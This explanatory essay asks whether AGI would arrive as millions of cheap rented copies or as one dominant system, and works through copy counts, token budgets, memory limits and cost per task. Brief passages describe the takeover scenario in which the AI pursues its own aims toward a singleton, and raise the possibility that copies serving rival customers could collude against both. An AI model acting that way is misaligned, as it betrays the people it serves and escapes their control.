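# AGI as cheap, mass-deployed software: would advanced AI arrive as millions of rented workers or as one system?

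## What the argument claims and what it competes with

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. One common view is that it would arrive as a cloud service. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a company that can afford to train such a model can also run a great many copies and rent them out as skilled workers. The rival view is that a single system, or the company or government that owned it, would pull so far ahead that nobody else could catch up. The form AGI takes would affect whether the first questions it raises are about wages and employment or about who rules.

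### Training once and running many times

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The models at issue are mostly language models, which take in text, and often images or sound, and produce text. That text can include computer code or commands to other software. Developers set the parameters through training. They feed the model enormous amounts of text, measure how badly it predicts each next piece, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this for weeks or months. Further training on tasks and human feedback makes the model follow instructions.

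When training ends, the developer has the model as a file. Running the model to do work is called inference. Models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and each token a model writes takes another round of arithmetic through its parameters. The cost of inference therefore rises with the amount of work, while the developer pays for training once, however many customers the model later serves.

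In *Train once, deploy many*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) compare the hardware needed to train a model with the hardware needed to run it. Developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. At 30 chips per group, 30,000 chips would make only a thousand groups, far short of millions, but each group with the parameters loaded can serve many customers' sessions at the same time. Below, a copy (or instance) means one such session, with its own task and working memory, rather than a group of chips.

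Suppose, for illustration, that training costs $1 billion and each copy costs $5,000 a year to run. A developer that ran one copy for a year would spend just over $1 billion on a single worker. If it ran a million copies for a year, each would cost $6,000, including $1,000 for its share of training.

The AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its publications. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* projects training runs that would need gigawatts of electricity, close to the average demand of a large city. In that report, the investment makes sense only if AI can automate a significant part of the economy's work. Developers have to earn such sums back, and renting out copies is the obvious way to do it.

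They do much of this renting through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model on the provider's computers and receive the answer, for a price per token. The customer never holds the model's parameters. To use a thousand copies, the customer sends a thousand requests at once, and can stop at any time by sending no more. The provider can raise the price, cap the volume or close the account. Open-weight models are an exception, since their developers publish the parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run them.

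Erdil and Besiroglu also show why this arrangement rewards size. They treat output as a function of two quantities, the computing power spent on training (T) and the computing power spent on inference (I), and they assume two things about it. Doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. And a developer can trade one kind of computing power for the other: if it divides T by some factor x, it can keep output the same by multiplying I by x^c, where c is a constant that their earlier work puts at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Together the assumptions give

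output ∝ I × T^c

With c = 1, doubling inference alone doubles a developer's output. Doubling training as well quadruples it, because the developer runs twice as many copies and each turns computing power into work more efficiently. The trade works only over a limited range, often a few powers of ten, and the formula leaves out any fall in prices that the extra output might cause.

Within that range, the formula implies that two firms, each with half the chips and training its own model, would together produce only half as much as one firm with all the chips. This is awkward for the rented-worker picture, because the same cost structure that pushes a developer to find a huge number of customers also favours having few developers.

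### Two versions of the forecast

The best-known statement of this picture is the definition of "powerful AI" that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He repeated it unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. It describes a model that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields, can use every tool available to a remote worker, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. The hardware that trained it can then run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances can work on unrelated jobs or collaborate as human colleagues would. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic sells access to such models, so his figures need an outside check.

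The numbers in this definition have different bases. "Millions" is based on projections of how large computing clusters will be by about 2027. The speed range comes from a simple comparison in a footnote to the 2024 essay, where Amodei notes that AI systems of the time could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. This measures only reading and typing, and he adds that slow software or the physical world may hold a copy back. In the 2026 essay, he also asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million such geniuses, a figure that Fortune (2026) reported alongside the millions of instances. He assumes the 50 million for a thought experiment about national security and does not derive it from hardware.

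An older, more modest version comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she drafted a report on when developers could afford the computing power to train "transformative" AI, by which she meant AI that makes economic growth about ten times faster. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), she described her working assumption as one trained model "replicated everywhere, used everywhere". Epoch AI's summary of the report similarly defines a transformative model as a single model whose many running copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her estimates were based on what she called a "virtual human", a system that could do the range of things a remote worker does, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly.

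Cotra's virtual human works at ordinary speed and is not a genius. She thought it would be enough to transform the economy, though not strictly necessary. Her definition is a better starting point for the rented-worker argument than Amodei's because it requires less advanced technology and includes the price, which his leaves out.

She used the single copied model as a stand-in that she could attach numbers to, not as a firm prediction. She told Filan that a collection of specialised models might transform the economy sooner, and that a shortage of training data or suitable training environments might delay the change even after the computing power became affordable. Her forecast therefore cannot settle whether the change would come from one unified program or from something spread out, like the Industrial Revolution, and she said her group had chosen the term "transformative AI" partly to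 avoid that argument.

### The competing picture

In the competing picture, one system or one owner gains a lead that rivals cannot overcome. The usual mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI that is good at AI research helps build a better successor, the successor does the same faster, and a lead of a few months keeps growing. Amodei thinks this loop has already begun, and wrote in January 2026 that AI might build its next generation without human help within one or two years. The leader might have little reason to rent out its best model when it could use the model itself. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Amodei warns that the country of geniuses might pursue its own aims, or that a dictator or rogue company might use it to dominate everyone else, and either could lead to a singleton.

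Both of his scenarios involve millions of copies. Someone who expects a single dominant power can accept everything in the definition of powerful AI, including the cheap copying, and still deny that the copies will work for millions of different customers. The number of copies therefore doesn't show which picture is right, although it strongly influences how large the effects would be in either.

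### Copies, workers and AGI

A million copies of a model would not necessarily do the work of a million employees. A copy starts its session knowing only what it learned in training and what the customer has supplied, whereas an employee learns the firm's habits over months, remembers last week's mistake, and keeps working when the instructions run out. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a virtual assistant and a virtual employee, which would have an ongoing role with defined responsibilities and a place in a team. It calls the existing examples of virtual employees primitive. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a trial of six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

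AI could also do an employee's work without being organized like an employee. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* raises the possibility that virtual employees will have to compete with collections of software that don't resemble a human worker. If a firm breaks an accountant's job into forty automated steps, it may no longer need the accountant, but the number of "AI accountants" it employs has no clear meaning.

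AGI has no agreed definition. Amodei avoids the term because he finds it imprecise and full of science-fiction associations. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at about human cost or less. Robots that could do most physical labour but cost more than low-paid workers would not meet this definition. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, set its threshold for transformative AI at replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. Either one broad system or many narrow ones, as in Eric Drexler's model of AI services, could meet that threshold.

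Here AGI means a model, or several models working together, that can do nearly all the work a skilled person can do through a computer. The definition leaves out cost because whether AGI would be cheap is one of the things in dispute, and including human-level cost would make it cheap by definition.

### Five claims that can fail separately

The rented-worker argument combines five claims. For example, a firm might want 1,000 analysts for one week to review the accounts of every company it is considering buying.

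1. The copies are many. The provider needs enough hardware to run 1,000 sessions for this firm on top of everyone else's. Without it, the firm waits in a queue or gets forty analysts.
2. They are cheap. Say that 1,000 human analysts would cost $2 million for the week. At $3 million the copies are of interest only to a firm in a great hurry. At $20,000 the firm would repeat the exercise every week, and look at companies it would never have paid a person to study.
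3. They can replace people. The firm has to be able to act on the reports. If it needs 500 of its own staff to brief the copies and check their work, it has bought a tool for 500 analysts.
4. They act separately. Each copy works on its own file, for this customer and nobody else. A thousand people make different mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all miss the same trick in the accounts. Copies that served two rival bidders might also, in principle, cooperate with each other against both.
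5. They are widely available. The rival bidder, a trade union or a firm in another country can hire the same analysts on similar terms. If the provider keeps its best model for itself, it can do the analysis and buy the companies.

Amodei's definition specifies the number of copies and their ability. The copies can act separately or together, and the definition leaves price and access open. He expects that in the long run AI will become so effective and so cheap that people lose their economic role, but thinks the human economy might keep working for a while even after the country of geniuses exists. Cotra's version also includes a low price and wide use, but assumes a lower level of ability.

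The outcome depends on which part of the argument fails. If the copies are plentiful, cheap and open to all but cannot replace people, the result is a large market in office tools. If they can replace people but their owner keeps them for itself, or they act as one system, the competing picture is right, even though the hardware is the same.

Some of the claims also depend on one another. When chips are scarce, customers bid up the price of a session, so copies will seldom be cheap if there are few of them. A copy that needs three attempts at a job uses about three times the computing power, so less capable copies raise the cost of each finished job and reduce the number of useful workers that the same hardware can supply.

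## Estimating how many AI workers the hardware could run

The number of workers that a stock of hardware can supply comes from one division:

copies = available computing rate ÷ (computing per token × tokens per second per worker)

Computing work is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). If a cluster of chips performs 10^18 FLOP/s and a model needs 10^12 FLOP for each token, the cluster can produce a million tokens a second. If each worker produces ten tokens a second, the cluster can run 100,000 workers.

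That is the number of copies running at one moment. A person works about eight hours a day, but the chips run for 24, so a copy that did as much per minute as a person would do three days' work every day. The same cluster would then supply 300,000 human-equivalent workers, each defined as the running time needed to produce one person's daily output. Some published estimates give the first number and some the second, so part of the gap between them comes from this factor of three.

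### Starting from the training run

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made an early estimate in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He estimated how many tasks GPT-4 could work on at once if OpenAI ran it with the same computing power it had used for training. OpenAI had not published the details, so he used an outside estimate that training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. He assumed that training lasted four months, or roughly 10 million seconds.

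To get the computing per token, he needed the size of the model, and for this he assumed that OpenAI had followed the Chinchilla rule. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published this rule in 2022. It gives the best balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, at about 20 tokens of text for every parameter. Training uses about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, so a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP to train. Setting this equal to 3 × 10^25 gives 500 billion parameters. Running a model takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, which here comes to 10^12 FLOP. The rest is division:

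3 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^7 seconds = 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s

3 × 10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 10^12 FLOP per token = 3 million tokens a second

3 million tokens a second ÷ 10 tokens a second per worker = 300,000 copies

These copies are sessions that share stored parameters because, as Davidson points out, the cluster had no room for 300,000 sets. He uses ten tokens a second because he defines an AI as "expert-human level" if each token it produces is worth a tenth of a second of a human expert's thought. GPT-4 fell well short of that, so 300,000 is the number of tasks it could have worked on at once and doesn't measure how well it would have done them.

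The size of the model drops out of this calculation. Write D for the number of tokens of training text and t for the length of training in seconds. The cluster's computing rate is then 6ND/t and each token costs 2N to produce, so

copies = 3D ÷ (t × tokens per second per worker)

Davidson's assumptions imply 10 trillion tokens of training text, and 3 × 10^13 ÷ (10^7 × 10) gives 300,000 again. A larger model needs proportionally more chips both to train and to run, so size alone doesn't increase the number of copies the training cluster can run. Training on more text does increase it, so a developer that trains a small model on a very large amount of text can run very many copies on the same cluster.

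Davidson's inputs now look a little off, in both directions. Outside analysts later estimated that training GPT-4 took closer to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. They also concluded that the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so processing a token takes perhaps 350 billion FLOP. If training lasted 100 days, those figures give about 700,000 copies. But Davidson also assumed that chips do as much useful arithmetic per second when running a model as when training it, and they usually do much less when running one. His answer is probably right to within a factor of a few, if ten tokens a second is a fair rate for a worker.

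### How the count grows with the models

Davidson then imagined two successors to GPT-4, each with ten times the parameters and training text of the one before. Each step multiplies the training compute by 100, but running the model also takes ten times as much compute per token, so the number of copies rises only tenfold, to about 3 million and then 30 million.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed, more generously, that a token from the best available model would keep costing about the same even as models improved. On that assumption, 100 times the computing power would run 100 times as many copies. He based this partly on prices. In 2024 OpenAI was charging less for GPT-4 than it had charged for the much weaker GPT-3 at its release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price.

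Aschenbrenner also had a theoretical reason to expect the cost per token to hold steady. Suppose that developers use 100 times as many chips and that better algorithms make each chip 100 times as effective for training. Effective training compute has then grown 10,000-fold, and under the Chinchilla rule the model should be 100 times larger. If the same algorithms also make a model of a given size 100 times cheaper to run, they offset the increase in size and the cost per token doesn't change. He concedes that training improvements don't always make models cheaper to run, but notes that developers have also found many savings that apply only to running them.

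Over a few generations of models, the two assumptions give very different numbers of copies. Projections of chip and power supply suggest that the largest training run possible by 2030 would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. With that increase, 300,000 copies would become 30 million under Davidson's rule and 3 billion under Aschenbrenner's.

The available evidence on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, supports Aschenbrenner on this point. Davidson projected that GPT-5 would need 10^13 FLOP per token. Epoch AI estimates that the real model needs between 10^11 and 6 × 10^11, guessing that it uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token. That is 17 to 100 times less than Davidson projected, and less than his figure for GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the model's size, but Epoch's guess would have to be far too low for Davidson's tenfold rise to be right.

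Aschenbrenner's own estimate, for 2027, uses prices instead of FLOP. He expected tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, which cost about $1 an hour to rent. OpenAI was selling GPT-4 Turbo tokens at $0.03 per thousand, so the price of one chip-hour bought 33,000 tokens. At that rate, about 30 million chips would produce a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens an hour would equal 167 million people working day and night, which he rounded up to 200 million. Setting aside half the chips for experiments left 100 million.

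He offers this to show plausibility and says the exact numbers don't matter much. But using prices builds in an assumption about the hardware. At those prices, a chip that earns $1 an hour produces only nine tokens a second, and it could have produced more if OpenAI was charging more than its costs. The figure of 6,000 tokens an hour matters even more, because it is the only one in the calculation that converts tokens into a number of people.

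### How many tokens one worker needs

People don't work in tokens, so forecasters estimate a human token rate from activities that involve words. An average typist types 52 words a minute, or 1.2 tokens a second. Aschenbrenner puts a person's inner monologue at 1.7 tokens a second, and reading at 238 words a minute is 5.3. Davidson uses ten tokens a second in his post, but in an interview he gave the rate as ten words, or 13 tokens. He means it as a generous total for everything a person reads, writes, says and thinks. Using the slowest of these rates instead of the fastest gives about eleven times as many workers.

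All of these figures measure the words a person gets through, but the hardware has to supply the tokens an AI needs for the same work. Recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, including false starts and checks hidden from the customer. When they work as agents, they also use tokens to read files, run commands and read the results. If a model needs ten tokens for every one a person would think, the hardware supports a tenth as many workers. Aschenbrenner says that his 100 tokens a minute already allows for this extra thinking, but that is true only if the AI is no wordier than a person.

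Longer reasoning can affect both when AGI arrives and how many copies can run. A developer might reach human-level work early by letting a weaker model think for a very long time about each problem. The first AGI workers would then be scarce, because each would need so much hardware, and would become plentiful only as developers found ways to get the same results with fewer tokens.

### Counting from the tokens served

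In October 2025, Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many tokens OpenAI was producing. In one, it estimated from press reports that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip analysts commonly use as a unit, and that 44% of this, or 480,000 chips, was running models for users. Allowing for the time chips spend waiting for data, it put their useful output at around 10^25 FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, GPT-5 could then produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

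For its second estimate, Epoch AI extrapolated from earlier traffic figures to about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day and assumed an average of 4,000 tokens per message, or 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for API customers brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. For comparison, Google reported 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day.

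To convert tokens into workers, Epoch AI first assumed that people think at 380 words a minute. That is about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would support about 80 million workers. This calculation treats a GPT-5 token as worth as much as a token of human thought, which Epoch AI had no strong reason to believe. It therefore added a second measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would support between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

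The table applies each of these measures to the same 19 trillion tokens.

| Measure of one worker | Tokens per second | Tokens per eight-hour day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing speed | 1.2 | 33,000 | 570 million |
| Aschenbrenner's inner monologue | 1.7 | 48,000 | 400 million |
| Reading speed | 5.3 | 150,000 | 125 million |
| Epoch AI's thinking speed | 8.4 | 240,000 | 80 million |
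| Davidson's ten tokens a second | 10 | 290,000 | 66 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, low end | 28 | 800,000 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, high end | 280 | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the range from METR's tasks alone, so the 80 million figure seems to have had little influence. That is reasonable, since only METR's figures measure what a model used to get work done. But they cover software tasks, and the ratio of tokens to human thinking time varies with the work. For translation, Epoch AI says GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

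Seven million AI workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but at most about a hundredth of the world's workforce. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. It also leaves out the 56% of OpenAI's computing power that was going to training and experiments. If the company had used that power to serve customers instead, the count would have more than doubled.

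On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used 17 to 170 times Aschenbrenner's figure of 6,000 tokens an hour, which would cut his 100 million workers to roughly 600,000 to 6 million. But Epoch AI's figures also imply that each H100 was producing about 460 tokens a second, compared with his figure of nine for an A100, and an H100 is only about three to six times as fast as an A100. He therefore underestimated both how many tokens a worker uses and how many a chip produces, and the two errors partly cancel.

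METR's figures also show why one copy of a model is not equivalent to one human worker. A model has to finish one token before it can start the next, and *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calculates that each token takes about 20 milliseconds on the hardware it considers. A copy can therefore produce about 50 tokens a second, however many other copies are running. At that speed, an hour of human work would take a copy 33 minutes at the low end of METR's range and five and a half hours at the high end. Matching one person's output at the high end would take about six copies working on separate tasks.

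Developers can make each copy faster by running fewer of them. Davidson treats the trade as proportional, so hardware that runs 10 million copies at human speed could instead run a million at ten times human speed. Aschenbrenner cites a less favourable rule from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in which the hardware for k³ copies can run one copy k² times as fast. With k = 5, the developer replaces 125 copies with one that is 25 times as fast, and total output falls to a fifth. A firm would accept that loss for urgent work that it can't divide, but would otherwise do better with more copies.

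### The comparison with the brain

An older method divides the available computing rate by an estimate of the human brain's, usually around 10^15 FLOP/s, instead of using tokens. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day is a little over 10^20 FLOP/s, enough for about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million workers is only 70 times larger. A 500-fold gap would require an estimate of about 50 million workers.

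Even a factor of 70 overstates the gap, because the 100,000 brains would run day and night while the 7 million workers would each work eight hours. Counted in eight-hour days, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20. That figure of 350,000 is only slightly below the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval.

The remaining gap arises because GPT-5 uses far less arithmetic than a brain is thought to use. At 10^11 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token and 8.4 tokens a second, it needs roughly 1 to 5 trillion FLOP/s, a few hundred times less than 10^15. This could mean that models do the same work with less computing, or that they still do less than a brain does and AGI will need more computing per worker. Nobody knows the brain's true figure to within a factor of ten, so this method can't show which explanation is right. It is mainly useful as a cautious lower estimate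 of how many workers the same chips could run if human-level work needed brain-like amounts of computing.

### The limit that memory imposes

The estimate so far counts only arithmetic, but each copy also takes up memory on the chips. For every token in a session, the model stores intermediate results that it uses to write later tokens. This store, called the key-value cache, is the copy's working memory. It grows with everything the copy reads and writes, and sessions can't share it as they can share parameters.

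A server with eight H100s has roughly 640 gigabytes of memory. If it runs the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the parameters fill about 140 gigabytes, and each token of working memory takes about a third of a megabyte. The remaining 500 gigabytes can hold about 1.5 million tokens, enough for 1,500 sessions of 1,000 tokens each at once, or 15 sessions of 100,000. If each copy had to keep a whole day of human thought in view, which Epoch AI puts at 240,000 tokens, the server could hold six copies.

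Long sessions also reduce the server's total output. To write one more token for every session, the chips have to read the parameters and all the working memory, which takes about 25 milliseconds when the memory is full. Each session, long or short, therefore gets 40 tokens a second. With 1,500 short sessions the server produces about 60,000 tokens a second, close to the limit of its arithmetic capacity, while with 15 long ones it produces 600 and leaves most of that capacity unused.

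Training avoids this problem because the whole text already exists, so the chips can work on all of its tokens at once. The same is true of reading a customer's documents. Writing is slower, and Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory, usually limits it in long sessions. Its estimate reflects this as low utilization, with chips doing only 5% to 30% of the arithmetic they could do in theory. Epoch AI suggests that a better model would count the total memory bandwidth that AI companies own.

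The limit is a serious problem for the rented-worker argument because the jobs that would make a copy resemble an employee are long. On the figures above, a million simultaneous sessions of 100,000 tokens would fill the memory of about 400,000 H100s before storing any parameters. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had 480,000 H100s for all its users in 2025. Epoch's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day is also based partly on chat messages that average 4,000 tokens. The same chips would have produced far fewer tokens if every customer had been running an agent for hours.

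Developers can loosen the memory limit. Newer model designs compress the working memory, and newer chips have more memory. When many sessions share the same text, a server can store it once, so a thousand analysts who start from the same briefing need only one copy of it. Agents can also replace their earlier work with a summary, although they may lose details they later need. Even with these methods, a fixed amount of memory holds half as many copies when each has to remember twice as much.

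### The count with figures from 2026

Token volumes have grown several-fold since Epoch AI made its estimate. In May 2026, Google said it was handling 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month (about 103 trillion a day), up from 480 trillion a month a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in its third-quarter results that the APIs for its own models were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or 46 trillion a day, more than four times the rate a year before. Hale (2026) reported in *Today, the token economy is emerging* that Chinese users had passed 140 trillion tokens a day by July.

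SanDisk estimates the worldwide total for 2026 at 150 quadrillion tokens, according to TechRadar. The company makes memory and storage for data centres, so it has an interest in a large number. It hasn't published its assumptions and calls the figures illustrative. An independent tracker, whose method is also unpublished, gives a similar total of 370 trillion tokens a day, or about 135 quadrillion a year.

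Dividing these volumes by Epoch AI's three figures for a worker's day gives the following counts.

| Source of tokens | Trillion tokens a day | Workers at 8 million tokens a day | At 800,000 | At 240,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 (Epoch AI) | 19 | 2.4 million | 24 million | 80 million |
| Google's model APIs, third quarter of 2026 | 46 | 5.8 million | 58 million | 190 million |
| All of Google, May 2026 | 103 | 13 million | 130 million | 430 million |
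| China, July 2026 | 140 | 18 million | 175 million | 580 million |
| World, 2026 (SanDisk) | 410 | 51 million | 510 million | 1.7 billion |

The 2026 rows overstate how many workers could be hired. Google reports tokens processed, which include the text its models read as well as the text they write, and an agent may reread its own growing record many times. If nine in ten tokens were read rather than written, Google's models would write about 10 trillion a day, and its figure in the strictest column would fall from 13 million workers to 1.3 million. The company-wide total presumably also includes a lot of routine work by small models, such as summarizing search results, that isn't comparable to an employee's work. The API figure is a better guide because it covers tokens that customers or their software requested.

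Another reason for caution is that 8 million tokens, the top of Epoch AI's range, may no longer be a high figure for a day's work. OpenAI's researchers now use around $600 of tokens each per day, and some use more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. The average market price in early September 2026 was 99 cents per million tokens, according to one index. At that price, $600 buys about 600 million tokens, 75 times Epoch AI's top figure. If the researchers were paying $10 per million, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5's output, they would still get 60 million a day.

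These tokens went to helping a researcher who is still doing the job, often in several sessions at once, so they don't measure what it would take to replace one. The agents may get through more than one person's work in a day, which would lower the tokens per worker. They may also spend most of their tokens on attempts the researcher throws away. If a human-equivalent day of difficult technical work did take 600 million tokens, Google's entire volume in May would support 170,000 workers, and SanDisk's world total would support about 700,000.

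The estimated number of workers therefore depends most on how many tokens each worker is assumed to use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has between 800,000 and 1.4 million chips, a range that changes the count by less than a factor of two. Its ranges for utilization and for computing per token each change the count by a factor of six. Assuming token use at the high end of METR's tasks instead of human thinking speed changes the count by a factor of 33, and assuming the OpenAI researchers' usage instead changes it by a factor of about 2,500.

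Forecasts for 2030 show the same imbalance. SanDisk expects the world's hardware to be able to produce about 10 quintillion tokens a year by then, and TechRadar contrasts this with a Goldman Sachs forecast about one-seventh as large. The lower forecast would support close to 500 million AI workers if a day's work takes 8 million tokens, but fewer than 7 million if it takes 600 million, about as many as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI alone in 2025.

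## Comparing the cost of an AI worker with a human one

The number of tokens a job takes also determines what it costs. In the estimate that put OpenAI's AI workforce at 7 million, Epoch AI used the example of a bug that takes a software engineer an hour to fix. The engineer would earn $50 to $100, while the 100,000 to a million tokens GPT-5 needs would cost $1 to $10. On those figures, the model is 5 to 100 times cheaper.

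That compares the price of one attempt with the price of a finished job. The engineer keeps working until the bug is gone, and usually knows when it is. The model may return a fix that doesn't work, so somebody has to test it before the firm relies on it.

### The cost of a result the firm can use

A fuller comparison divides the cost of trying by how often a try succeeds:

cost per accepted result = (cost per attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

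If half of all attempts succeed, the firm needs two on average to get one good result, and it pays for the tokens and the review each time. Suppose an attempt uses $10 of tokens and an engineer on $75 an hour spends 16 minutes, or $20, reviewing it. Each accepted fix then costs $60 at a 50% success rate and $37.50 at 80%.

The engineer could have fixed the bug for $75, so the model saves money in both cases, but far less than it would if tokens were the only cost. Most of the remaining cost is the engineer's time. At a 50% success rate, an accepted fix would still cost $40 if tokens were free. Cutting the review from 16 minutes to eight would save as much as making tokens free.

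The model is worth using here if it succeeds more than 40% of the time ($30 ÷ $75). If the firm also reviews its engineers' work, that review adds to the cost of human work. With a $20 review and a 95% success rate, an engineer's accepted fix costs $100, and the model's break-even rate falls to 30%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Often the chance is lower, because a model that misdiagnosed a bug once is likely to do so again. In the extreme case, a 50% success rate means that the model always fixes half the bugs and never fixes the other half. If the firm allows three attempts before handing a bug to the engineer, the easy bugs cost $30 each, while the hard ones cost $90 for the attempts plus $75 for the engineer. The average is $97.50, more than the $75 it would cost to have the engineer fix every bug.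 Handing bugs over after one failed attempt lowers the average to $67.50.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer misses one failure in five, the firm accepts 60% of attempts instead of 50%, and the cost per accepted fix appears to drop from $60 to $50. But one in six accepted fixes is now faulty. If each faulty fix does $300 of damage, that adds an average of $50 per accepted fix, bringing the true cost to $100. Without any review, each fix would cost $10 in tokens and $150 in expected damage.

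Paying for a review is a waste when mistakes do little damage. If a faulty fix did only $20 of damage, unreviewed fixes would cost $20 each. Cheap copies therefore have the clearest advantage in work where errors matter little or where a computer can do the checking, for example by running a program's tests.

### Why long tasks cost more than their output suggests

Epoch AI's example uses the price of the tokens a model generates, but most of the tokens an agent processes are input. At each step, such as running a command, the model's input is the whole record of the session so far, with the newest result at the end.

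If every step adds k tokens to the record, the model reads k tokens at the first step, 2k at the second and nk at the nth. The total after n steps is

k(1 + 2 + ... + n) = kn(n + 1)/2

which grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. An agent that works for twice as many steps writes twice as much and reads about four times as much.

Providers have reduced this cost through caching. They keep the key-value cache from the previous step, so the chips process only what is new, and they charge much less for the stored part. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a paper that itemizes the AI work behind it, lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Sol per million tokens as $2.00 for fresh input, $2.50 for input stored for reuse, $0.20 for rereading stored input and $10.00 for output.

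The table applies those prices to an agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each step, 200 of which it wrote itself.

| Steps | Input tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 million | $2.65 | $0.47 |
| 100 | 5.1 million | $10.30 | $1.44 |
| 200 | 20 million | $40.60 | $4.88 |
| 400 | 80 million | $161.20 | $17.76 |

The agent's own writing costs only 80 cents over 400 steps. Caching cuts the whole bill to about a ninth, but cached tokens still cost a little, so in long sessions the bill again grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Going from 200 steps to 400 multiplies the cached bill by 3.6.

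In real coding work the saving is smaller. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of agents fixing bugs in open-source software, at list prices for Kimi K3. Stored input made up 90% to 94% of the tokens but only 27% to 38% of the cost, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens and at least half of the cost. Those shares imply that stored input cost a tenth as much as fresh input, as it does for GPT-6 Sol, and that the runs would have cost 3.4 to 4.4 times as much without the discount. So for sessions of this length, caching has removed most of the extra cost of rereading.

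The discount applies only while the provider still stores the record and the start of the record hasn't changed. If an agent rewrites its early notes or waits too long for a reply, the provider charges full price to reread everything. Periodically replacing the record with a summary also stops the cost from growing quadratically.

Published costs per task can also be too low because they leave out crashed runs. *WorkFactory* (2026), a study of training agents for professional work, prices fresh input, stored input and output tokens separately at October 2026 rates. But it averages only the runs that ended without a technical error, and a customer would normally pay for the tokens in the crashed runs too.

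### What agents cost by the hour

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, converted these bills into hourly rates. He started from a METR chart that shows how spending more on tokens lets an agent complete longer tasks with a 50% success rate. He then divided the cost of a task by the hours a skilled person would need for it to get the agent's hourly cost.

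Each agent has a task length at which its hourly cost is lowest. At that length, the cost ranged from $0.40 an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The human engineers cost at least $120 an hour.

The agents became much more expensive on the longest tasks they could manage. Grok 4's rate rose to $13 an hour by the point where extra spending barely helped. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate, on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could complete half the time. These are costs per attempt, so an agent that costs $120 an hour and fails half the time costs twice as much per finished task as the engineer, not counting the cost of checking its work.

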